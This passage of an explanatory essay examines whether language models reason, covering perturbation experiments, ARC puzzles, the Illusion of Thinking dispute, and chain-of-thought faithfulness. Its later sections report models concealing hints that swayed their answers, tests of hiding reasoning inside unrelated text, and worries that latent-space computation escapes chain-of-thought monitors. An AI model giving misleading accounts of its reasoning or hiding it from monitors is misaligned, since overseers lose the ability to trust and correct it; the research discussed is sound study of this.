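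In a second experiment, which caused larger drops in accuracy, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a remark to maths problems that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model and by 17.5 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Subtracting the five looks like a shortcut learned from schoolbooks, where nearly every number in a problem is needed.

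In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues took eleven tasks and changed an assumption in each that nearly all the training text shares. One task was to add in base 9. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1, and then 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, which gives 100. The procedure is the same except for the number at which we carry. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts list positions from one, or a chessboard on which knights and bishops had swapped places. Wu and colleagues also asked simple questions to check that the models had taken in the new assumption. GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 and much worse in base 9. Across the tasks, models generally did better than chance under the new assumptions but clearly worse than under the usual ones. These results are hard to explain if the models had only memorised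 answers, or if they had a fully general procedure and nothing interfered with it.

These models are now several generations old, so the numbers are out of date. It is still unclear what such a drop means, partly because people also reason better about familiar things. Psychologists often show this with four cards. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible faces are D, F, 3 and 7. Which cards must we turn over to test the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on the back? The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people get this wrong. If the rule is instead that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, the logic is the same, but most people correctly choose beer and 16.

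In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and language models problems of this kind, along with syllogisms and simpler inferences. The models' accuracy depended on content in much the same way as people's. If a drop in accuracy on unfamiliar content showed that models can't reason, it would show the same about people.

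However, the comparison with people doesn't show that the models reason. People may solve the beer problem by remembering what a barman checks, which in Shea's terms would be a content-specific step for them too. The comparison is also no defence when models fail after changes that wouldn't trouble people. Few adults who can solve a word problem about 31 apples would struggle with the same problem about 44 pears, and *GSM-Symbolic* had no human comparison group.

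### Right answers from unintended rules

The Santa Fe Institute researchers instead asked models to state the rule behind each answer. They used ConceptARC, a simpler relative of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to find that rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has 480 of these puzzles, built around 16 concepts such as inside and outside. A model usually receives the grids as text, with each colour replaced by a digit from 0 to 9.

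One item shows a row of colours, and the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. Beger and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the digits that occurred least often, sorted them, and returned the second smallest. This rule fits all the examples and happens to give the right grid. But the digits are arbitrary labels for the colours, so the rule could fail if somebody numbered the colours differently.

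OpenAI's o3, given text grids and access to Python, got 75.6% of the items right, and people got 73%. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7% of people's. The comparison is not quite fair, because people saw coloured pictures and so had no digits to sort, and the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. It also assumes that the model used the rule it stated. Beger and colleagues found that the rule and grid agreed in over 90% of the cases they examined, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it.

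With pictures instead of text, judging o3 only by its output grids would underestimate it rather than overestimate it. Its accuracy fell to 29.2% with Python and 5.6% without it, mostly because it had trouble reading the grids. But with Python it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the items, so it had often found the right rule and failed to apply it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes a related objection to treating ARC as a test of general reasoning, which is that a five-year-old who beats a model at these puzzles has the advantage of 500 million years of evolution in vision.

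Newer models solve most of the puzzles in the original ARC, so *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether a model that solves a puzzle can also use the puzzle's rule in five other ways. The model had to write the rule as a program, tell correct examples from faulty ones, invent a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of 400 standard puzzles. Those three and two Chinese models passed all five tests on only 21–58% of those puzzles, and on 1–8% of 50 new puzzles written for the study.

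Part of this gap is arithmetic, since a model that passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues report a baseline calculated this way. Models also often contradicted their own rule after correctly writing it as a program, which is more telling because somebody who has really learned a rule should be able to recognise an example that breaks it. However, the researchers don't report how often people pass all five tests, and they mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort.

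In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested whether openly available models could apply the same rule repeatedly, using 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. This is a sign of inconsistency, as Mondorf and colleagues say. But a model with a 63% chance on every grid, regardless of the puzzle, would complete only about 1% of the puzzles. A rate near 24% therefore means that the successes cluster in particular puzzles, as they would if a model had found a reliable rule for some puzzles and not for others. Accuracy also varied a lot by concept. Qwen3.5-27B got 83% of the grids right in puzzles about centres and 33% in puzzles about counting.

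### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known sceptical experiment came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) worried that models had seen the usual mathematics tests in training, so they used four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
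|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs from the first of three pegs to the last, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty square, by sliding and jumping forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 crossings for 3 pairs |
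| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top ones | Depends on the arrangement |

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with closely related models that answer without a long chain of thought, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens, and a program checked every move.

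Shojaee and colleagues found three regimes. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The researchers call this drop a collapse, and two other results made it seem more than a matter of difficulty. As the puzzles approached the point of collapse, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. And when the prompt included a step-by-step algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

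*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment largely written by Claude Opus, objected to the design of the tests. At about ten tokens a move, a Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 discs takes some 82,000 tokens, more than the models could write. Some models had also cut their lists of moves short, saying they wanted to avoid an overly long answer. Worse, the River Crossing tests included unsolvable puzzles, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and the marking program scored the models as failing them.

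Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. Nearly all the answers were correct, though there were few trials. This shows that the models could produce the algorithm, but not that they could carry it out. They may also have memorised a program, since programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct, and the revised version of the Apple study leaves out River Crossing with six or more pairs. It also leaves out the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 discs. But the objection about output limits doesn't explain the main result. The collapse came at around eight discs, which need 255 moves or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that this is far below the limit and suggests that the models misjudge how much they can write. That might explain why a model stops early, but not why it makes a wrong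 move before stopping, and with eight discs the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) kept Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers short by asking for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position reached so far. The model still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs. In River Crossing, with only solvable puzzles, it reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three.

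This makes sense once we look at the solutions. With four seats, one pair can take another pair across, come back alone and repeat. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, none of which requires any planning. With three seats no such routine works, and the solver has to search for a sequence that never breaks the rule about who can be left together. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. This may also explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in River Crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the training text contains fewer examples of River Crossing, which is also plausible.

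### Does a collapse show that a model isn't following an algorithm?

Suppose a model follows the right algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi but occasionally slips. If it makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the whole puzzle with probability p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. The results depend heavily on p:

| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
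|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 4% |

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will solve nearly every Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five discs and almost none with twelve, even if it uses the same method throughout. So a collapse in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model has no algorithm. DeepSeek-R1's results are quite consistent with a constant error rate per move. It solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight discs, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate it should solve about 3% of the puzzles with nine discs, so it could easily solve none in 25 attempts. Occasional errors would also explain why providing the algorithm didn't help, since a model that already knows the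 steps gains little from reading them.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that R1 still collapsed, and slightly earlier, when they removed the random choice of tokens. This rules out bad luck in sampling as the main cause, but slips remain possible because the network can give a wrong token the highest score.

The data on first errors support a better objection. If the chance of a slip were the same for every move, the first error should come at about the same place whatever the number of discs. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs and fewer than 50 with twelve, so something about the larger puzzle made each move less reliable.

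Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve a loss of reasoning. They also found that a constant error rate fits the data poorly. In their account, attention is always slightly off, the small errors add up over a long text, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and a number q that counts the directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

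accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 80%, 63%, 40% and 16%. Accumulated errors thus produce a flatter start and a steeper fall, which looks more like a collapse. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three reasoning models. It fitted most of the results well but deviated in some cases and failed completely in one.

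Some later studies treat a sudden drop in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) proposed that accuracy would decline gradually with real algorithmic reasoning and collapse with pattern matching. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and report abrupt drops. But they also note that small errors compound into a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi, even when every step has the same chance of being right. If so, the sharpness of the drop doesn't distinguish the two. The kinds of error would be more informative. A system that executes an algorithm with occasional slips should make legal, sensible moves until it slips, and should do better if it can check its work.

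Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that the Apple results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, but he gave no data, and the six models that Utsho and colleagues tested are all older than GPT-5.5. He may well be right, because raising accuracy from 99% to 99.99% per move would increase a model's chance of solving the puzzle with ten discs from almost zero to 90%. That would show that newer models make fewer mistakes, but not that the older ones had no algorithm or that the newer ones have a different one.

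### What the results of 2026 rule out

Meanwhile, models began to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem in one attempt. The problem is to determine how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no efficient algorithm can achieve even a slightly better approximation than the standard one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

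Scores on ARC-style puzzles rose almost as quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to ARC, in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. In November, the foundation verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

The proofs show that language models can do more than return stored answers, because nobody had written these proofs before. Block's complaint that his machine only echoes its programmers therefore doesn't apply. The proofs also show that models can sustain a long argument, so the collapse on disc puzzles isn't caused by a general limit of a few dozen steps. A model can get a number right by luck or by an unintended rule, as with the middle colour, but it can't plausibly guess a long proof, because a single invalid step would spoil it.

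Some mathematical systems are reliable partly because they use other software. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses the proof checker Lean to test its steps, so its proofs are evidence about the model and the checker together. According to Bubeck, the unit distance proof came from the model's own chain of thought, without Lean. A published success can show that a model is able to solve a problem, but to judge its reliability we also need to know how often it fails on comparable problems.

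Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, holds a modified form of one sceptical hypothesis. He thinks that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which means they find pieces of reasoning in what they learned from the training text and combine them into something plausible. A checker can then accept or reject the result. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He doesn't deny that the mathematical results are real.

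This hypothesis now has to explain a great deal. Mathematicians also build proofs largely from known techniques, and a proof is new because of how it combines them. If retrieval can find a combination that experts missed for decades, it would meet the lower bound for inference described earlier, and perhaps exceed it. To remain an alternative to reasoning, the hypothesis has to predict something that retrieval can't do. A good candidate is solving an easy problem whose parts rarely occur together in the training text. A system that stitches pieces together should do worse on that problem than on a difficult one of a kind the training text covers well, while a system with general procedures shouldn't.

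The hypothesis that models often rely on shortcuts also remains plausible. A model that proves a theorem may still fail to recognise an example that breaks a rule it has just written, as happened in the *PotARCin* tests, although nobody has published results from those tests for the models of late 2026. The 30-point gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores also shows that the same model can score very differently depending on the test conditions.

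A correct proof doesn't show whether the model would use the same procedure on problems with different content, or whether the text it wrote along the way helped produce the proof. Bubeck thinks it's more productive to discuss what models can do than how they do it. That position is defensible in mathematics, since we can check a proof without knowing where it came from. Mitchell's reason for wanting "the right answer for the right reason" applies mainly outside mathematics. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from a model often can't check it in time, and has to judge whether a method that worked on earlier patients will work on this one.

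## Is the written chain of thought the reasoning?

If a chain of thought showed how a model reached a diagnosis, a doctor with no time to check the diagnosis could read the chain of thought instead. People who read it that way usually accept three claims: that writing out steps improves the model's answers, that the written steps cause the answer, and that the steps mean the same thing to the model as to a reader. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim. The other two seem to hold for some chains of thought and fail for others, and a reader often can't tell which.

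### Why writing steps improves answers

Mitchell, who is sceptical about much else, told Quanta Magazine of chain of thought, "It works. It improves things." Part of the reason is that a single pass through the network can do only a limited number of steps in sequence. To find e in the scrambled list "d = c, b = a, e = d, a = 7, c = b", a model has to carry the 7 from a to b, then to c, d and e, and each lookup depends on the one before. A transformer that does one lookup per layer needs four layers for this list. It can use fewer if, at each layer, it links every variable to its source's source. The distance covered then doubles at each layer, so ten layers could handle about a thousand links. But the number of layers is fixed, and a long enough list will need more than the model has.

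A model can get around this by writing out each step. It writes "a = 7", then "b = 7", then "c = 7", and each new line takes one lookup because the value it needs is already in the text. A list with a million links takes a million lines but no extra layers.

Two groups proved general results of this kind in 2024, and Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) draw on both in *State over Tokens*. Merrill and Sabharwal considered transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. In a single pass, these can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. If a widely held assumption in complexity theory is true, following assignment chains of any length is outside that class. If the transformer can first write a number of tokens that grows polynomially with the length of the problem (for example, n² tokens for a problem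 of length n), it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Li and colleagues showed that roughly T written tokens are enough to imitate a circuit with T logic gates. These proofs concern what a transformer could do with suitable matrices, which training may not find.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. They calculated upper limits on it for Google's Gemma models. Any longer computation has to pass through the text. So if a problem requires one, we know from the mathematics alone that the written tokens help to cause a correct answer, unless the model guessed or remembered it. We know much less about the role of the text in problems that fit into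 one pass. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may have computed "Austin" before writing anything.

### Do the written steps cause the answer?

One way to find out is to replace the words in the chain of thought with meaningless tokens. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained a small transformer, with 34 million parameters, to decide whether a list contains three items that add up to zero. It did badly on the longer lists, of up to twelve items, when it had to answer at once, but solved them when it could produce a row of dots first. Merrill told Quanta Magazine, "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense."

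Dots can help because the network runs all its layers at every position in the text. Twelve items form 220 groups of three, and the model can check different groups at different dots and collect the results at the last position. But a dot doesn't carry a result forward, so all the checks must run in parallel within the same number of layers. No number of dots would let a model follow a very long chain of assignments. The model had trouble learning to use the dots and needed training examples designed to teach it. The experiment shows that a model can do useful work while writing nothing meaningful if the work divides into parallel parts, but it doesn't show that ordinary models treat their text as dots.

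In a 2025 study described by Quanta Magazine, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, removed steps that leading openly available reasoning models had written themselves. They found that between 30% and 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to mathematics questions, and the models did almost as well without half of the steps. The training method may be partly responsible, because DeepSeek's procedure rewards the useless remarks in a correct output along with the useful ones.

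A step that can be removed without changing the answer isn't necessarily fake, though. If somebody adds up a restaurant bill twice and gets the same total, the second addition doesn't change their answer, but we would still count it as part of their reasoning. If a chain of thought contains both additions, removing either one changes nothing, as may happen when one of two redundant components is ablated. The figures also imply that 40% to 70% of the steps did affect the answer.

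A chain of thought can also leave out causes of the answer. Researchers test for this by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a complete chain of thought would mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in only 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

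OpenAI reports a similar pattern in a much stronger model in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the "Health Queries: Patient Opinion" test, a planted influence shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. Oddly, Astra's final answers were in one respect more candid than its chain of thought, because they sometimes acknowledged the influence. They did so more often than the answers of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

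The hint experiments show that the text is incomplete, but not that it has no effect on the answer. The remark about the professor might lead the model to write an argument for C, and the argument might then lead it to answer C. A reader would then see the argument, which is a real cause of the answer, but not the remark that prompted it.

### Do the steps mean to the model what they say?

Kambhampati's group tested this by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, giving them records of a standard search algorithm along with the solutions. Then the researchers swapped the records, so that each maze came with the search record of a different one. Quanta Magazine reports that models trained on incorrect or irrelevant records did no worse than the others. Models trained only on correct records sometimes wrote invalid ones and still found the right path. Any benefit these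 models got from writing out steps therefore didn't come from describing the search accurately.

A model that has only seen mazes has no reason to use words in their ordinary sense, but a chatbot starts out using them much as people do because its developers first trained it to predict natural language, as Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* explains. Reinforcement learning can then change how it uses them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the written steps as latent variables, which this kind of training shapes only through the final answer. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese is a mild example of the drift that can follow. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning probably doesn't give models an incentive to write faithful chains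 of thought.

Another group at Arizona State University, Zhao and colleagues, asked in the title of a 2025 paper whether chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage. They trained small models from scratch to transform strings of letters in two ways. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models did very well on combinations of operations they had practised and failed almost completely on new combinations. Sometimes they wrote the wrong steps and got the right answer. This can happen because the two operations give the same result in either order, so APPLE becomes CCYRN both ways. A model that has practised only one order can write out that order when the problem asks for the other and still get the right answer.

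Zhao and colleagues conclude that the apparent reasoning disappears once problems depart from the training data. That is a fair description of their models, but the models were tiny and had learned only a few operations on letters. With so little variety, memorising each combination is easier than learning a general procedure. General procedures are much more useful to a model trained on trillions of words, so the experiment shows what can go wrong but not how often it does in a chatbot.

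Some of OpenAI's tests on Astra are more relevant to current models. In one, Astra had to solve a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters throughout its chain of thought. It complied, and the calculation it wrote was still readable and correct. In another, OpenAI asked Astra which official people called the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra's chain of thought described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, but its answer was correct. The answer clearly didn't come from the chain of thought, but the question only required the model to recall a name.

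OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. When a problem required written steps, the steps apparently had to be about the problem. This is some of the best evidence that the words in a leading model's chain of thought have roughly their ordinary meaning when the model needs them to solve a problem. But it is only a failure to find a counterexample, and a model's plain-English description of its own computation can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's was when it was asked how it had added two numbers.

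### Three readings of the same results

Kambhampati explains these results by approximate retrieval. He compares the written tokens to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory: they make the model more likely to retrieve something useful, and their content barely matters. This explanation fits the mazes and the idle steps well, but not the chain of assignments. Suppose a model working through a thousand links writes "b = 9" where it should have written "b = 7". If it is using its text, every later line should then have 9 as well. The error matters because of the content of the mistaken line, which Kambhampati's explanation doesn't account for.

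Levy and colleagues think the tokens in a chain of thought are stored state. They imagine a person with a problem written on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and they can add one word to the board before each reset. They would write whatever will be useful after the next reset, perhaps in a private shorthand, and would leave out most of the thinking they did between resets.

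Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. The last is

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42.

A program that computes the numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 one at a time needs the earlier ones to get to 42, but the list leaves out the multiplications and hardly explains the result. The program could also compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second, leaving 1, 5, 42. Or it could add 10 to everything it writes and subtract 10 when reading it back, which gives 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program needs every number in that last list, but anyone who reads them literally will be misled.

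The state account fits the results from the assignment chain, the omitted hints and the swapped maze records. (The dots are harder to explain this way, because a row of dots stores nothing and only gives the network more positions to work at.) But the account is compatible with almost any result, including an entirely truthful chain of thought, since plain English is one way of storing state. To show that a model uses a private code, researchers would have to decode it, or at least show that changing a step affects the answer in a way the words don't predict. Levy and colleagues also overstate their evidence when they say the text is not a faithful explanation, since the studies they cite show only that it often isn't.

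Bubeck takes the text much more literally. He said of the unit distance proof that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and invited readers to look at the chain of thought. But according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI had released a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another OpenAI model. The company hasn't published raw chains of thought since 2024, so outsiders can't check his description against the original. His view does fit long mathematical solutions well, because the steps build on each other and a reader can follow them. The hint experiments aren't a decisive objection to it, because people also misreport what influenced them.

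Some of Bubeck's colleagues at OpenAI sound less sure. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, titled his essay on such models *An Alien Mind* (2026). He also helped to supervise the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, in which Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

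Every researcher Quanta Magazine spoke to accepted that results from small or open models may not apply to the strongest ones. The omission of influences does occur in a stronger model, since OpenAI found it in Astra. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the idle steps do too, because checking requires access to the raw text. Astra writes shorter chains than its predecessor, which could mean that it pads less or that it does more of the work without writing it down. The maze and letter-string results show that a transformer can write steps whose ordinary meaning is irrelevant to its success. Showing that this happens in a large language model would require a similar intervention on one.

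### When the computation moves from text into activations

Developers can also give a model more serial steps without having it write anything, by running the same layers several times before it produces a token. Engineers call this recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that sends each token's vector through its 22 layers twice, which gives it 44 layers of computation with the stored weights of 22.

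A written token from a vocabulary of 50,000 passes on at most about 16 bits of information, and a person can read it. A loop passes on the whole vector of thousands of numbers, which nobody can read without tools such as probes and interventions.

Raschka also summarises a 2025 study by Geiping and colleagues, who trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening layers, four layers that repeat and two closing layers, so 32 loops amount to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. More than about eight loops hardly helped on a test of choosing plausible endings for everyday descriptions, but scores on school mathematics and programming problems kept rising. Another 2025 study, *Beyond Parameters*, found that looping left the amount of memorised information nearly unchanged but improved performance on multi-step mathematics. Both results suggest that extra loops help a model work things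 out more than remember them.

The subject became controversial on 1 September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* linked OpenAI's forthcoming model to recurrent depth and warned that such models would reveal less of their thinking. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI used the method for only part of the architecture. In a post quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worried about a progression towards a model that "reasons entirely or almost entirely in latent space", meaning in its activations.

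Astra is some way from that, if the reports are right. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that the loops probably run through the layers for one token and don't carry a hidden state from each token to the next. A computation too long for one pass would still have to go through the text. Raschka noted in September that OpenAI had not confirmed the use of loops. Pachocki replied publicly that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

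Yet Astra can do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models could. OpenAI reports that this includes tasks that require an immediate numerical answer, so the model can't write its working in the answer instead. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without a chain of thought, measured by how long people take, may have grown about tenfold. If Pachocki's figure is right, greater depth is unlikely to explain all of that increase.

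Wang, Low and colleagues found that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without written steps, but so does lower perplexity, meaning that the base model predicts text better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this correlation. Raschka compares the effect to a mathematics exam, in which a well-prepared student needs less scrap paper. If this explanation is right, models will write out less of their reasoning as they improve, whether or not developers add loops.

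Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, studied what hidden reasoning can consist of. They trained five versions of a four-layer model on problems made of statements such as "A is B" and "B is C". The model had to work out which of two candidates a starting term leads to. One version answered directly, one wrote out a proof, and one got six identical pause tokens, much like the dots. The other two fed their final vector back in as the next input six times, without turning it into a token. In training, the right answer was three to six links from the starting term. The versions that fed back vectors were nearly perfect at those distances, and the one that wrote proofs also did well.

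With seven to twelve links, the vector versions did best and the proof-writing version did worst. Cheng and Zhang traced the proof-writing version's failure to a shortcut it tended to take at the start of a proof, choosing the next term by how many statements led into and out of each option. When they changed those counts but not the right answer, the model's first step and final answer often changed.

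They also intervened on the vectors. They exchanged two links in a problem so that the other candidate became correct, then copied a vector from the altered run into the original run. In one of the two vector versions, this often switched the answer to the one for the altered problem. Copying an early vector was enough when the exchanged links were early in the chain, but only a later vector worked when they were late. We would expect this if the model searches outwards from the starting term and the vectors record how far it has got. The model's procedure also worked on chains longer than any in training, so it is a good candidate for what Shea calls non-content-specific computation, although the model wrote none of it down.

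The comparison with written proofs is of limited use because Cheng and Zhang trained the proof-writing version to imitate proofs they supplied, while the vector versions could learn any method that gave the right answer. None of the models had learned a language before this training, so the poor result for written steps may not apply to a chatbot, whose training data includes many proofs.

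## When does a neuron or a feature represent something?

Cheng and Zhang made a claim about representation when they took their vectors to record how far a search had got. Researchers make the same kind of claim when they call a neuron a Texas neuron. The oldest way to support such a label is to collect the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and look for something they share. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers in the mid-2010s inspected neurons by hand and found some that seemed to track quotation marks, brackets or line length. Researchers usually label sparse autoencoder features, too, by looking for what their most strongly activating inputs share.

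### How a label can mislead

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that a label for a neuron based on one collection of text can seem convincing but fail on others. The researchers studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that learned to fill in missing words. They looked up the sentences that most activated neuron 221 of its last layer in several collections of text. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date, such as "On 16 June 2006". In novels, they described somebody taking a document out of a briefcase or a card out of a pocket.

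Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both saw a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets that came from neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. But they also both saw a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets that came from random directions in activation space. There is no reason to expect a random direction to represent anything the model learned, yet its top sentences looked as meaningful as a neuron's.

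Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and therefore alike. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences on Quora are not close to the furthest in novels. Some patterns held more widely. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27% of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 23% in one of the Wikipedia collections, but for only 7% in both.

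One remedy is to use several kinds of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one particular next token, and drew each neuron's top examples from at least two sources. But it studied the neurons only near their highest activations, and a neuron may respond to other things at lower activations.

### Information, use and error

Even a label that held for every text would establish only a correlation. Smoke is correlated with fire, and philosophers would say it carries information about fire, but most wouldn't say it represents fire. Shea thinks there is still no strong consensus about what representation is, but many theories share two conditions, which Millière and Buckner call information and use. A state represents X only if it reliably carries information about X and the system's later processing depends on that information. For a Texas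 neuron, this means its activation must indicate that the text concerns Texas, and some of the model's output must depend on that information.

Many philosophers add that a representation must be able to be wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that information in the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict sense can't be wrong, because smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. In Millière and Buckner's example, flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state stands for whatever causes it, it stands for "fly or bee", and the frog is never mistaken. The same problem arises for a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet and labelled "transit infrastructure". According to Beckmann and Queloz, it became active on trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, but also on wormholes. We could call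 its response to wormholes a mistake, or say that the feature stands for something broader than transit infrastructure.

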